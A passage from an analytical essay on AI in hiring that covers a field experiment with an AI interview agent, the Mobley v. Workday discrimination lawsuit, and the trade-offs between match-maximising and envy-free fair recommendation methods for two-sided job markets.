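Jabarian and Henkel tested a more recent tool, an AI voice agent that interviews applicants. They ran the experiment in the Philippines with PSG Global Solutions, a firm that recruits customer service staff for large American and European companies. Between March and June 2025 the firm received 70,884 applications, of which 67,056 were eligible. The researchers randomly assigned 40,103 to an interview with the AI, 13,557 to an interview with a human recruiter, and the rest to a choice between the two. The AI followed the same interview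 guide as the recruiters and said at the start that it was an AI. In every group, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and a standardised test, then decided whether to make an offer.

Applicants in the AI group were 12% more likely to receive an offer than those in the human group (9.73% compared with 8.70%), although the firm's recruiters had expected the AI to do worse, if anything. Applicants in the AI group were also 18% more likely to start a job and 17% more likely to stay for at least a month. Most of this gain came from the additional offers. Among people who accepted an offer, those the AI had interviewed were only 6% more likely to start work.

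The recruiters knew who had conducted each interview, and they judged their own interviews in one group and the AI's in the other. They gave the AI's applicants higher scores, so some of the extra offers may reflect generosity. But if recruiters had lowered their standards, the people they hired should have been less productive, and Jabarian and Henkel (2026), in a later version of the paper, report no such decline. They think the AI helped because its interviews were more consistent and drew out more of the information recruiters need.

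Applicants generally didn't mind being interviewed by an AI. Of those who had a choice, 78% picked it. In a follow-up survey, applicants interviewed by the AI and those interviewed by humans were about equally willing to recommend the firm, and 3.3% of the AI group reported gender discrimination, compared with 6.0% of the human group. Only 14% of those invited completed the survey, so these figures are less reliable. However, 5% of applicants ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and 7% of interviews had technical problems. Recruiters needed about twice as long to review the AI's interviews as human ones, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*.

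The setting was unusually favourable to candidates. The firm had a steady demand for staff, and its recruiters mainly judged whether each applicant was good enough, so offering one person a job didn't have to mean rejecting another. An employer with a single post can't hire 12% more people, even if its interviews improve. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory role at the firm after the study ended.

AI interviews can also shift work from employers to applicants. In an experiment in *Better Together* (2025), researchers advertised four positions, received 4,323 applications and invited every applicant to an AI interview, which 1,108 people completed. Such interviews take 30 to 40 minutes, according to the paper, so these applicants spent at least 550 hours on them in total. An employer that pays little for each additional interview has no particular reason to invite fewer people.

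### Why Ana ends up at Z

In the six-party example, the employers' values for assignments 1 to 6 add up to 16, 16, 20, 17, 21 and 18. Employers as a group therefore do best under assignment 5, where X hires Ben (9), Y hires Chloe (2) and Z hires Ana (10). This assignment gives Ana her last choice of job, even though every employer prefers her to the other candidates.

This happens because all three employers value Ana at 10, so the total depends only on where Ben and Chloe work. They add most at X and Y, which leaves Z for Ana. A system that gave her wishes even a little weight would be less likely to send her there.

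Under assignment 3, the best one for candidates, employers get 20. Moving to assignment 5 would give employers 1 more and candidates 4 less, since Ana would drop from 9 to 4 and Chloe would rise from 3 to 4. The employers would also disagree about the move, because Y would lose 8 by getting Chloe instead of Ana, while Z would gain 9.

"Serving the employer" therefore has the same ambiguity as "serving the job seeker". Vendors mostly sell to one employer at a time, and a tool that served only X, only Y or only Z would recommend Ana. All three employers would approach her and two jobs would stay empty, as in the first section. To reach a total of 21, a platform would have to act for employers collectively and avoid matching Ana with X, although each would prefer the other to what assignment 5 gives them.

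The example also makes the result look better than it is by assuming that Ana is worth 10 to Z however she feels about the job. She might turn it down or leave after a month, so there is some reason to ask candidates what they want even if the system serves only employers.

### Mobley v. Workday

A lawsuit in California is testing what happens when software does part of the employer's job. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday in 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. He says that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software from 2017 onwards and that every employer turned him down. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he had applied.

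US federal law forbids employers to discriminate on these grounds, and the statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Workday argued that the statutes did not cover it because it was a software vendor. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected that argument in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). On her reading, a vendor can be an employer's agent, and so liable itself, if the employer has delegated to it a function that employers traditionally perform. Such functions include rejecting applicants and choosing whom to interview, whether a person or a program does the work.

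Lin contrasted this with an employer using a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and discard everyone over 40. The spreadsheet's maker would not be the employer's agent, because the spreadsheet does not help decide whom to hire. Mobley alleges that Workday's tools do help decide, by recommending some applicants and rejecting others.

The judge was also concerned about a gap in the law. At the hearing, Lin asked about a vendor that knowingly sells a tool that rejects graduates of historically Black colleges, without telling the employers who use it. Workday's lawyer accepted that nobody could sue an employer for intentional discrimination unless the employer knew what the tool did, so apparently nobody would be liable if the vendor weren't.

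Lin dismissed Mobley's claim that Workday was an employment agency, because he had found the vacancies himself and had not shown that Workday finds candidates for employers. A job board that brings vacancies to people's attention might count as one. Lin also dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination, because knowing that a tool has a discriminatory effect is not the same as intending it. Lin let the claim of disparate impact go forward. Such claims concern practices that significantly disadvantage a protected group, regardless of intent. When deciding whether to dismiss a claim, a court assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so Lin accepted a legal theory without deciding whether the software discriminates.

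In May 2025 Judge Lin gave preliminary certification to a collective action on age. This let Mobley's lawyers notify people aged 40 and over who had applied through Workday since September 2020, so that they could join the case, and more than 15,000 did. Workday had objected that it doesn't recommend applicants, but Lin pointed to the company's website, which advertised "job recommendations", and to the grades from Candidate Skills Match.

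The lawsuit against Workday expanded again in June 2026. According to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), a Reuters report, Judge Lin ruled that California's discrimination law could cover applicants outside the state because Workday had allegedly acted from its California headquarters. Lin also let the plaintiffs argue that the software screens out disabled people through indirect signs such as gaps in employment, but dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. Workday called the allegations false and said its tools assess only qualifications and make no hiring decisions.

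The plaintiffs then asked the court to let them sue on behalf of much larger classes of applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings Workday made in reply on 10 November 2026. One opposes the classes, and the other asks the judge to break up the age collective. Workday mainly argues that it only supplies software and "made none of the decisions" at issue. It says that each customer chooses which features to switch on, that recruiters and managers decide whom to reject, and that a court would therefore have to examine agency job by job. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the 15,000, and that the plaintiffs' expert had no data on age and gave no opinion on causation.

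The argument about customers' choices is serious, but Barach and colleagues' findings suggest that recommendations can matter a good deal when a recruiter is deciding which applications to open, even if a human makes the final choice. A ranking that determines which applications get opened is very different from a grade that the recruiter never looks at.

Workday also argues, less persuasively, that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. Most applications end in rejection or silence anyway, and people who join such a lawsuit have probably had more of both than other applicants. A better test would compare success rates for older and younger applicants, with the features on and off.

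Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

### Working for one side, owing duties to the other

A system can owe duties to people it doesn't serve. An estate agent works for the seller but may not turn buyers away because of their race. Likewise, if Workday is an agent of employers, it shares their duty not to discriminate against applicants, but the applicants don't become its clients, and it has no obligation to find Mobley the job that would suit him best. The software can still pursue the employer's objective, within limits that protect the applicant.

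Those limits matter most when the employer's own preferences are the problem. Mobley alleges that one Workday tool can learn that an employer disfavours applicants from a protected group and then recommend fewer of them. Workday says that this tool only connects employers to other companies' features. If the allegation were true, the software would be serving the employer's revealed preferences and helping it break the law. The argument from legal responsibility counts against such a tool, because an employer that has to answer for its decisions is better off without software that repeats its prejudices.

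American courts usually settle these duties after somebody sues, though New York City already requires annual bias audits of automated hiring tools. The European Union has set duties in advance through its AI Act, which classes AI systems used in employment as high-risk and requires risk management, human oversight and monitoring once a system is in use. Galdón-Clavell, citing the European Commission, reports that a simplification package agreed in May 2026 postponed the deadline for companies to comply to 2 December 2027.

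An employer can't easily meet such duties alone if the vendor keeps its methods secret. TalentClue did not tell Barcelona Activa how it matched and ranked people, how much weight it gave each signal, or whether it had tested for bias. The agency's analysts could see the profiles a search returned but had no record of the people it had left out.

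## The case for making the most matches

Candidates and employers share an interest in matching, because neither gains anything unless the employer offers the job and the candidate accepts it. On the third view, a platform should therefore choose all its recommendations together, so that they produce as many matches as possible or the greatest total gain.

Every match gives one candidate a job and one employer a worker, so both sides have the same total number of matches. A platform that maximises this total doesn't have to choose which side to favour. Su, Bayoumi and Joachims (2021), in *Optimizing Rankings for Recommendation in Matching Markets*, call the total "arguably a sensible proxy for societal goals" such as low unemployment. They also point out that users remain free to decide whom to pursue, because the platform only orders the lists.

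The platform has to choose the lists together to avoid congestion. In the six-party example, congestion left two of the three jobs empty when each candidate saw only their favourite vacancy.

### The expected number of matches

Tomita and Yokoyama (2026), in *Balancing Fairness and High Match Rates in Reciprocal Recommender Systems*, turn this aim into a formula. It multiplies the same four chances as the chain in the first section, except that both sides now receive lists from the platform, and a match forms when a candidate and an employer each pick the other. Write p for the chance that the candidate would pick the employer after reading its entry, and q for the reverse. Write a for the candidate's chance of reading the employer's entry, and b for the reverse. The platform may vary the order of a list at random, so a and b are averages over the positions where the entry might appear. For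 each pair,

chance of a match = p × q × a × b

Adding this up over all pairs gives the expected number of matches. Tomita and Yokoyama call the sum "social welfare", although it counts matches without measuring how good they are.

The platform controls a and b, and the problem is difficult because the formula multiplies them. Suppose a market has two candidates and two employers, X and Y. Everyone reads only the first entry on their list and would accept anyone. The platform can get two matches by pairing the first candidate with X and the second with Y, or the other way round. Suppose it instead chooses a plan halfway between these, in which each list independently puts each option first half the time. Each of the four possible pairs then matches with a probability of 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%, so the expected number of matches is only one.

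Mathematicians call such a problem non-convex. In a convex problem, a mixture of two plans is always at least as good as the two plans are on average, and a program that keeps making small improvements will end up at the best plan. Here, the plans in between two good ones can be worse than both, so the program can stop at a plan that no small change improves, even though a better one exists.

Tomita and Yokoyama's method improves one side's lists at a time. While the employers' lists stay fixed, b is constant for each pair, so the best lists for candidates are easy to find. The program finds them and moves the current lists a tenth of the way towards them. It then does the same for employers while the candidates' lists stay fixed, and repeats the cycle 100 times.

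Updating each side's lists in turn can still miss the best result. Suppose that in the same small market the first candidate and X are certain to pick each other, as are the second candidate and Y, while the other two pairs would match only half the time. If the lists start with the worse pairs, the first candidate sees Y, and X sees the second candidate. Changing only one side's lists doesn't help, because the first candidate and X can't match until each appears on the other's list. The program therefore stays at one expected match when two are possible.

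### Why a two-way score is not enough

A simpler system would multiply p by q and sort each user's list by the result. This two-way score reflects both the candidate's and the employer's preferences, but it leaves out everyone else in the market. Su and colleagues argue that any such "local" score is inadequate when employers can assess only a limited number of applicants.

Suppose two candidates would each certainly apply to employer X if shown it, and would apply to employer Y with probability 0.9. Both employers would accept either candidate, but each reads only one application. X has the higher two-way score for both candidates, so a system that ranks by this score shows them both X. They both apply there, and only one match results. Showing one of them Y instead would give 1.9 expected matches.

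Su and colleagues proved that when lists follow candidates' preferences alone, the number of matches lost can grow in proportion to the size of the market. Their proof uses a market in which all candidates slightly prefer the same employer, each employer has a different favourite candidate, and users read the second entry on a list only 10% of the time and nothing below it. With 100 candidates and 100 employers, ranking by candidates' preferences gives at most about 11 expected matches. Showing nearly everyone their second choice first gives at least 99, and candidates are only one percentage point less likely to want that job than their first choice.

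A two-way score would do well in that market because it would steer most candidates to the employer that likes them best. It fails when employers also agree about whom they want. In Su and colleagues' simulations, the two-way score did as well as their method when everyone's preferences were random. When all candidates ranked employers the same way and all employers ranked candidates the same way, it did no better than ranking by candidates' preferences.

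An applicant's place in the employer's pile also depends on which stronger candidates apply, and there are soon too many possible combinations to calculate. Su and colleagues therefore used the applicant's average place. If someone is equally likely to be first or third, and the chance of being read is one divided by the position, the true chance is the average of 1 and 1/3, or 67%. The shortcut uses the average position, second, and gives 50%. For reading patterns like this one, it never overstates the number of matches, so a program that raises the estimate raises the guaranteed minimum number of matches.

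### How many more matches

Su and colleagues tested the method on two sets of real preferences. One came from a service they had built to help 925 people at a computer science conference find others to meet, and the other from 500 men and 500 women on a dating site. They simulated matches using estimates of who would like whom. On the conference data, ranking by users' own preferences gave 604 expected matches, the two-way score 764 and the joint method 824. On the dating data, the figures were 844, 957 and 1,199.

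More than 88% of the conference users could expect more matches under the joint method, but the rest could not. In the dating data, few users would have benefited from being the first to switch while everyone else kept the old ranking, which is a problem for a platform that needs people to adopt the system voluntarily.

Tomita and Yokoyama ran similar tests with 75 users on one side and 50 on the other. The table shows the expected number of matches as users' tastes become more alike. A user can have several matches, so the totals can exceed 75.

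| Method | Tastes unrelated | 40% shared | 80% shared | Identical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each user's own preferences | 78.9 | 72.9 | 75.3 | 79.6 |
| Two-way score | 132.9 | 100.5 | 81.0 | 79.6 |
| One-to-one pairing, repeated for each list position | 134.9 | 105.6 | 84.8 | 81.4 |
| Match-maximising method | 136.4 | 107.9 | 90.5 | 79.5 |

When tastes are unrelated or only 40% shared, most of the benefit comes simply from considering both sides. The joint method improves on the two-way score by less than 3% when tastes are unrelated. When tastes are 80% shared, it improves on it by 12%, a larger gain than the two-way score makes over ranking by each user's own preferences. When tastes are identical, the joint method finds fewer matches than the simpler pairing method, so it can't have found the best plan. Tomita and Yokoyama suspect that it got stuck as described above. Job seekers probably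 agree a good deal about pay and famous employers, so the columns on the right may be more relevant.

Slow computation used to be a serious obstacle to maximising matches. With 100 employers and 150 candidates, Su and colleagues' method took more than 10 hours on a laptop in Tomita's tests, while Tomita's method, MODE, took a few seconds. MODE gives each candidate the list that would bring them the most matches, given what everyone else currently sees, and repeats this until the lists stop changing or start to cycle. It usually found about as many matches as the slow methods, and only about 10% of candidates could have had a better list. So if gains are measured by the number of matches, a platform may be able to do well for the whole market while leaving few individuals worse off than they could have been.

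Most of these results come from simulations and dating data, and there is less field evidence on joint recommendations. Chiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Recommendations Without Inducing Congestion*, worked with New York City's public schools, where pupils compete for limited places much as candidates compete for jobs. They used simulations of past admissions to limit how many pupils would hear about each high school programme. In a randomised trial, 5.6% of the 444 applicants who received recommendations got into a recommended programme, compared with 3.3% of the 822 who received none. That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.071). No recipient who applied to a recommended programme was rejected by it. The trial had no group with uncoordinated recommendations, so it can't show how much the coordination helped.

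The closest test with jobs is a French experiment reported in Behaghel, Dromundo and colleagues (2024), *The Potential of Recommender Systems for Directing Job Search*. It covered about 1.2 million job seekers and 100,000 establishments. Chiang and colleagues describe its recommendations as designed to maximise potential employment while allowing for congestion. According to the Banque de France's version of the paper, *Encouraging and Directing Job Search*, encouraging people to use the system raised women's job-finding rate by 2%. Part of this increase came from women searching harder rather than from better recommendations.

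### Adding up everyone's gains

A platform that knows how much people value each match can aim for the greatest total welfare instead of the most matches. The table shows the totals for the six-party example. The last column shows the totals with employer X's values multiplied by ten, so that Ana is worth 100 to X, Ben 90 and Chloe 30.

| Assignment | Candidates | Employers | Total | Total with X's values × 10 |
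|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ana–X, Ben–Y, Chloe–Z | 19 | 16 | 35 | 125 |
| 2. Ana–X, Ben–Z, Chloe–Y | 15 | 16 | 31 | 121 |
| 3. Ana–Y, Ben–X, Chloe–Z | 22 | 20 | 42 | 123 |
| 4. Ana–Y, Ben–Z, Chloe–X | 20 | 17 | 37 | 64 |
| 5. Ana–Z, Ben–X, Chloe–Y | 18 | 21 | 39 | 120 |
| 6. Ana–Z, Ben–Y, Chloe–X | 20 | 18 | 38 | 65 |

With the original values, assignment 3 has the highest total, 42. Ana, Ben, X and Y each get 9 or 10, while Chloe gets 3 and employer Z gets 1. Because no assignment has a higher total, nobody could gain without someone else losing. But this is a weak guarantee, because it holds however little Z gets.

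After the multiplication, assignment 1 has the highest total, by 125 to 123. Moving from assignment 3 to assignment 1 gives X and Ana their first choices instead of their second, but Ben loses 4 and Y loses 5. X gains 1 from the move on the original scale, which is far too little to justify it, but 10 on the new scale, which is just enough.

Everyone's ranking is the same on both scales, and nothing X does would reveal which scale is right. On either scale, X prefers Ana to Ben and Ben to Chloe, and is indifferent between hiring Ben for certain and taking a 90% chance of Ana with a 10% chance of an empty post. X's choices show how much it values one candidate relative to another, but not whether filling the post matters more to X than a job matters to Ben.

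To add up gains, the platform has to compare them between people, which requires an outside standard. Economists call this the problem of interpersonal comparisons of utility. One common answer is to put everyone on the same scale, as the six-party example does by making each party's best option worth 10. But that assumes Chloe's favourite job matters as much to her as Ana's does to Ana, even if Chloe is about to lose her home and Ana has savings. Asking people how much they care doesn't solve the problem either, because anyone who knows the platform adds up the answers has a reason to exaggerate.

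Some comparisons are still possible. Most people would agree that a first job after a year of unemployment matters more than a slightly better shortlist for a large firm. A public employment service could give extra weight to people in greater need and defend that choice openly. But it would then be judging whose gains count for more, a judgement that the appeal to total welfare had seemed to make unnecessary.

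### Counting hires instead

A platform could avoid these comparisons by counting hires. Each hire counts as one no matter who is hired, so multiplying X's values by ten doesn't change the total.

But the count treats every hire as equally good. Each of the six assignments fills three jobs, so they all tie, even though two of them send Ana to her last choice. The platform can use the count to avoid crowding everyone into X, but not to choose among the six assignments.

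Tomita and Yokoyama's model would break the tie with probabilities. Suppose each value divided by 10 is the chance of saying yes, and the platform shows each user one option. Assignment 3 then gives 1.83 expected matches, and the next best, assignment 5, gives 1.38. But in assignment 3 Chloe and Z have only a 3% chance of matching, so they add almost nothing to the total. A platform that maximises expected matches has little reason to work on hard cases like theirs.

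The model also counts a match whenever two parties pick each other, which is closer to an interview than to a hire. An employer with one vacancy and five mutually interested candidates contributes five matches but can make only one hire. For dating, Sekiya and colleagues propose counting "effective dates" instead, which include only one match per person per day because a person who forms several can pursue only one. In their simulations, a limit on the most popular users' expected matches reduced total matches by 21% and raised effective dates by 7% compared with the platform's existing system. When they introduced the limit in one region of Japan, it had no statistically significant effect on effective dates across all users.

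A job platform that can observe hires should therefore count filled posts, and perhaps track whether people stay. To choose between two hires, it would still need to measure quality, which would again require a comparison between people.

### Compensating the losers through pay

Another reply is that wages can compensate those who lose. If Y benefits greatly from hiring Ana, it can pay her to give up X. Economists study this in models of matching with transferable utility, where the two parties to a match can divide its value as they like.

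Suppose one point in the six-party example is worth one unit of pay to everybody. Under assignment 3 with no change in pay, Ana and X would both rather have each other. If Y raises Ana's pay by 4 and X cuts Ben's by 1, Ana gets 13 and Y 6, Ben gets 9 and X 10, and Chloe and Z still get 3 and 1. Ana and X would have 20 to share if they matched with each other, but they already have 23 between them. Y has to offer Ana as much as 4 more because Z would otherwise bid for her, and Ben has to accept slightly less because Chloe would take his job for lower pay. At these wages, no candidate and employer can both do better by leaving their partners for each other.

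In general, if some other assignment had a higher total, at least one pair in it would have more to share than its two members currently get, so they would have a reason to break away. When pay can adjust freely, bargaining therefore pushes the market towards the highest total. It also gives the scale a meaning, because a value now shows how much someone would pay or give up. If X really would pay ten times as much as before, it could outbid Y for Ana, and the result would be assignment 1.

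The reply holds only if pay can change. Many employers advertise a fixed salary, public bodies use pay scales, and minimum wages and collective agreements limit how far pay can fall. If X can't pay Ben less than it advertised, or Y can't pay Ana more than her colleagues, the compensation doesn't happen.

Even flexible pay compensates only some of the losers. It moves value only within a pair, so Z can get at most 4, the whole value of its match with Chloe, and only if Chloe gets nothing. If X outbids Y for Ana, nobody has to compensate Ben for the job he loses. Measuring value in money also still compares people, because it assumes that a unit of pay matters equally to everyone. This gives more influence to those who can afford to bid.

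Some recommenders use the mathematics of transferable utility without any money changing hands. One that Tomita and three colleagues proposed in 2023 scores each pair by how much they like each other, then multiplies the score by a factor for each user, which is smaller for users whom many others want. The factors act like prices and spread applications across the market. In Tomita and Yokoyama's test with 80% shared tastes, a version of this method produced 80.4 expected matches, compared with 81.0 for the two-way score and 90.5 for the match-maximising method. A candidate whom the scores steer towards a less popular employer also gets no extra pay for going there.

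## The case for sharing opportunities fairly on both sides

Assignment 3 has the highest total welfare in the six-party example, but it leaves Chloe and employer Z with very little. People who put fairness first think a platform should give up some of that total to help those two. Places near the top of a list are scarce, and the platform decides who gets them. If it keeps giving them to the same people, others who are just as deserving may never be noticed.

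Tomita and Yokoyama illustrate this with one employer and two candidates, call them Dora and Emil, who would both certainly pick the employer. If the employer read their profiles, it would certainly pick Dora and would have a 98% chance of picking Emil. It always reads the first profile on its list but reads the second only half the time. The platform gets the most matches by always putting Dora first, which gives her one expected match and Emil 0.49. If they took turns at the top, Dora could expect 0.75 matches and Emil 0.735. The total would fall only from 1.49 to 1.485, about a third of one per cent. So when Dora always comes first, Emil gets a third fewer matches than he would from taking turns, because of a two-point difference in appeal that could easily be a prediction error.

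### Envy over the chance to be seen

Economists call an allocation envy-free if nobody would prefer another person's share to their own. Allocations of actual jobs are rarely envy-free. Ana, Ben and Chloe all like X best, so the two who don't get it will envy the one who does.

Tomita and Yokoyama instead apply the test to the opportunity to be recommended, which for a candidate means their positions on all the employers' lists. A candidate envies a rival if they could expect more matches by taking the rival's positions while keeping their own tastes and appeal to employers. Emil envies Dora when she always comes first, because her position would double his expected matches from 0.49 to 0.98. A candidate who gets fewer matches only because employers like them less doesn't count as envious. The same test applies to employers' positions on candidates' lists. Recommendations are doubly envy-free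 if no candidate envies another candidate and no employer envies another employer.

Putting every list in random order always avoids envy, since everyone then has the same opportunity, but it can be wasteful. If Dora wanted the job, Emil didn't, and the employer read only the first profile, a random order would waste the employer's attention on Emil half the time. The platform needs a rule that avoids both envy and waste.

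### Why multiplying protects those with least

Tomita and Yokoyama's rule uses Nash welfare, which multiplies people's gains instead of adding them. Raising someone from 0.1 expected matches to 0.2 doubles the product, while raising someone from 1 to 1.1 increases it by only 10%. If anyone gets nothing, the product is zero. For Dora and Emil, the product is 0.49 when Dora always comes first and 0.55 when they take turns.

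The rule would have them take turns even if the employer hardly wanted Emil. If the employer would pick him only 10% of the time, every plan's product would shrink by the same proportion, so equal turns would still have the highest product. But expected matches would fall by more than a fifth, from 1.05 to 0.825. A sensible platform would therefore decide who is suitable enough to be on the list before applying the rule.

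The method multiplies all candidates' expected matches together to get one product, and all employers' expected matches to get another. Like the match-maximising method, it improves one side's lists at a time. It adjusts the employers' lists to raise the candidates' product, since those lists determine candidates' opportunities, and adjusts the candidates' lists to raise the employers' product. It maximises the logarithm of each product, which turns multiplication into addition. An extra match is then weighted by one divided by the number of matches a person already expects, so it counts ten times as much for someone who expects 0.1 as for someone who expects 1.

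Tomita and Yokoyama proved that if everyone reads only the first entry, lists that neither step can improve are doubly envy-free. If people read further, the lists are still nearly envy-free, as long as everyone has enough close equivalents on their own side. The proof doesn't guarantee that the program will find such lists.

A platform may want to accept some envy in return for more matches. For this, Tomita and Yokoyama replace each side's product with

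W = (1/α) × (U₁^α + U₂^α + …)

where U₁, U₂ and so on are the expected matches of each person on that side, and α (alpha) is a number between 0 and 1 that the platform chooses. When α is 1, W is the total number of matches. As α approaches 0, maximising W becomes the same as maximising the product. Compare someone who expects a quarter of a match with someone who expects one. An extra match for the first person counts the same as for the second when α is 1, twice as much when α is 0.5, and almost four times as much when α is close to 0.

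The exact calculation is slow because at every step the program has to find the best table of probabilities for each user's list. The table has a row for every option and a column for every position, and each row and column must add up to 1. A shortcut called the Sinkhorn algorithm gives every entry a positive number, with larger numbers for entries that would help the objective more, and then rescales the rows and columns in turn until they all add up to 1. The exact method took more than 1,000 seconds with 50 or 75 users on the larger side, while the shortcut took about 200 seconds with 200 or 300 users. Tomita and Yokoyama acknowledge that a platform with millions of users would need something faster.

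### The cost in matches

The table shows results for the simulated market, with 75 users on one side and 50 on the other. A case of envy is one user envying another on the same side, and up to 8,000 cases are possible.

| Shared tastes | Matches, match-maximising | Matches, Nash | Envy, match-maximising | Envy, Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 136.4 | 136.0 | 21 | 0.1 |
| 40% | 107.9 | 105.6 | 84 | 0.2 |
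| 60% | 97.6 | 92.1 | 738 | 0.7 |
| 80% | 90.5 | 79.6 | 2,465 | 2.1 |
| Identical | 79.5 | 71.3 | 3,877 | 2.5 |

Fairness costs almost nothing when people want different things. When 80% of their tastes are shared, it costs 12% of matches.

The real data come from dating, so they aren't direct evidence about employers. Tomita and Yokoyama took 200 men and 200 women who had interacted often on a Japanese dating service, estimated their preferences from their likes and refusals, and simulated the matches. They also calculated the Gini index, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone can expect the same number of matches and 1 when one person gets them all. The table gives the index for each sex.

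| Method | Expected matches | Cases of envy | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match-maximising, exact | 111.4 | 765 | 0.52 and 0.60 |
| Nash, exact | 90.4 | 45 | 0.38 and 0.48 |
| Match-maximising, Sinkhorn | 96.6 | 3,634 | 0.55 and 0.64 |
| α = 0.8, Sinkhorn | 93.4 | 1,146 | 0.48 and 0.58 |
| α = 0.6, Sinkhorn | 95.3 | 548 | 0.46 and 0.55 |
| α = 0.4, Sinkhorn | 89.1 | 170 | 0.43 and 0.52 |
| α = 0.2, Sinkhorn | 86.4 | 74 | 0.42 and 0.51 |
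| Nash, Sinkhorn | 79.0 | 61 | 0.40 and 0.49 |

With exact calculation, the Nash method reduces envy by 94% and matches by 19%. Losing a fifth of the matches would be serious if they were jobs, though Tomita and Yokoyama call the method's match numbers competitive. An intermediate α looks better, since lowering α from 1 to 0.6 with the shortcut removes 85% of the envy with a loss of about one match. However, the shortcut itself makes the results much worse. The exact Nash method produces more matches and less envy than the shortcut does in any of the last three rows.

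Reducing envy meant giving up more matches in data from a speed-dating experiment with 551 participants, a dataset too large for the exact method. The Nash shortcut gave 132 expected matches and 35 cases of envy. Repeated one-to-one pairing, the simpler method from the previous section, gave 180 matches and 1,754 cases of envy.

### Why Chloe gets her first choice

In the six-party example, multiplying the six parties' values changes which assignment is best.

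| Assignment | Total | Product | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ana–X, Ben–Y, Chloe–Z | 35 | 9,000 | 1 |
| 2. Ana–X, Ben–Z, Chloe–Y | 31 | 3,200 | 1 |
| 3. Ana–Y, Ben–X, Chloe–Z | 42 | 24,300 | 1 |
| 4. Ana–Y, Ben–Z, Chloe–X | 37 | 10,800 | 1 |
| 5. Ana–Z, Ben–X, Chloe–Y | 39 | 28,800 | 2 |
| 6. Ana–Z, Ben–Y, Chloe–X | 38 | 36,000 | 3 |

Assignment 6 has the largest product. Moving to it from assignment 3 lowers total welfare by 4 but raises the lowest welfare any party gets from 1 to 3. Chloe rises from 3 to 10 and Z from 1 to 10, while Ana, Ben, X and Y each lose between 4 and 6.

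The product also avoids total welfare's problem of scale. Multiplying X's values by ten makes all six products ten times larger, so assignment 6 still has the largest product, with 360,000 against 243,000 for assignment 3. The platform therefore doesn't have to decide whether filling X's post matters more than Ben's job. Choosing the assignment that is best for the worst-off party does depend on scale. If X's values were divided by ten, X would get only 0.3 in assignment 6, and assignments 1 and 2 would have the highest minimum.

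The product depends on what counts as zero. Suppose Ana already has a job worth 3 to her, and the platform counts only what she gains beyond it. Z then counts as a gain of 1 instead of 4. The product falls to 9,000 for assignment 6 and to 16,200 for assignment 3, so Ana gets Y. She now gets a better job because she has less need of a new one, which is an odd result for a rule meant to protect the worst off. Measuring everyone's gains relative to being unemployed would avoid this, but the platform would have to defend that choice separately.

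### When both sides can get fair treatment

In *Two-Sided Matching Meets Fair Division*, Freeman, Micha and Shah (2021) studied markets where each party has several matches, such as interviews, and the platform doesn't use lotteries. Eliminating all envy is often impossible in such markets, so they allow envy that would disappear if the envied party lost one match. They require this standard to hold on both sides, for any values consistent with people's rankings.

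Suppose five candidates and five employers have two interviews each, and everyone ranks both groups from 1 (best) to 5. If the candidates take turns in that order to choose the best employer with a free slot, employer 1 meets candidates 1 and 2, and employer 2 meets candidates 3 and 4. Employer 2 may still envy employer 1 after either of employer 1's interviews is cancelled. In a fairer timetable, candidate 1 meets employers 1 and 3, candidate 2 meets employers 2 and 4, candidate 3 meets employers 1 and 5, candidate 4 meets employers 2 and 5, and candidate 5 meets employers 3 and 4. The employers' interviews follow the same pattern, so if any candidate or employer envies another, cancelling one of the other's interviews can remove that envy.

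Freeman and colleagues proved that such a timetable always exists, and that a program can find one quickly, when the members of each side rank the other side identically and both sides have the same total number of slots. If the members of either side disagree in their rankings, there may be no such timetable. The exception they found is when the members of one side still agree, both sides are the same size and everyone has exactly two matches. These results require the timetable to be fair for any values consistent with the rankings, so a platform that has the actual values might sometimes find a fair timetable where rankings alone are not enough.

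Agreement thus makes fairness achievable in this model, but in Tomita and Yokoyama's simulations it means that fairness leads to many lost matches. The results are compatible because Tomita and Yokoyama allow random lists, which can always remove envy, and they measure how many matches are lost by removing it.

Another standard is the maximin share, which is what the worst-off person on a side would get if the platform divided the matches as equally as possible. Freeman and colleagues describe a market with seven people on each side, where each person gets three matches and values the people on the other side from 6 down to 0. The platform can give everyone on one side a total value of 9, but then someone on the other side gets 8 or less. In a larger example, no matching gives one side its maximin shares and also keeps the other side's envy within one match, even though everyone on the same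 side has the same preferences.

These results apply better to interviews and recommendations than to hires. *Fair Division with Two-Sided Preferences* (2022) and *Two-Sided Fairness in Many-to-One Matching* (2025) both point out that the one-match allowance is meaningless for people who get only one place each, because removing the envied person's only job leaves nothing to envy.

A platform could instead balance opportunities over time. *Almost Envy-free Repeated Matching in Two-sided Markets* (2020) gives an algorithm that limits envy over repeated rounds while choosing the most valuable matching in each one. This works if people either like each other or don't, and the feeling is always mutual. When it isn't always mutual, no algorithm can guarantee both. Candidates often want employers that don't want them, so a job platform can't count on this guarantee.

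### What people in recruitment call fair

In *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring*, Kaya and Bogers (2025) interviewed 40 people about fairness at Jobindex, a recruitment agency that runs Denmark's largest job portal and employs Kaya. They spoke to 10 recruiters, 16 other employees, nine job seekers and representatives of five companies.

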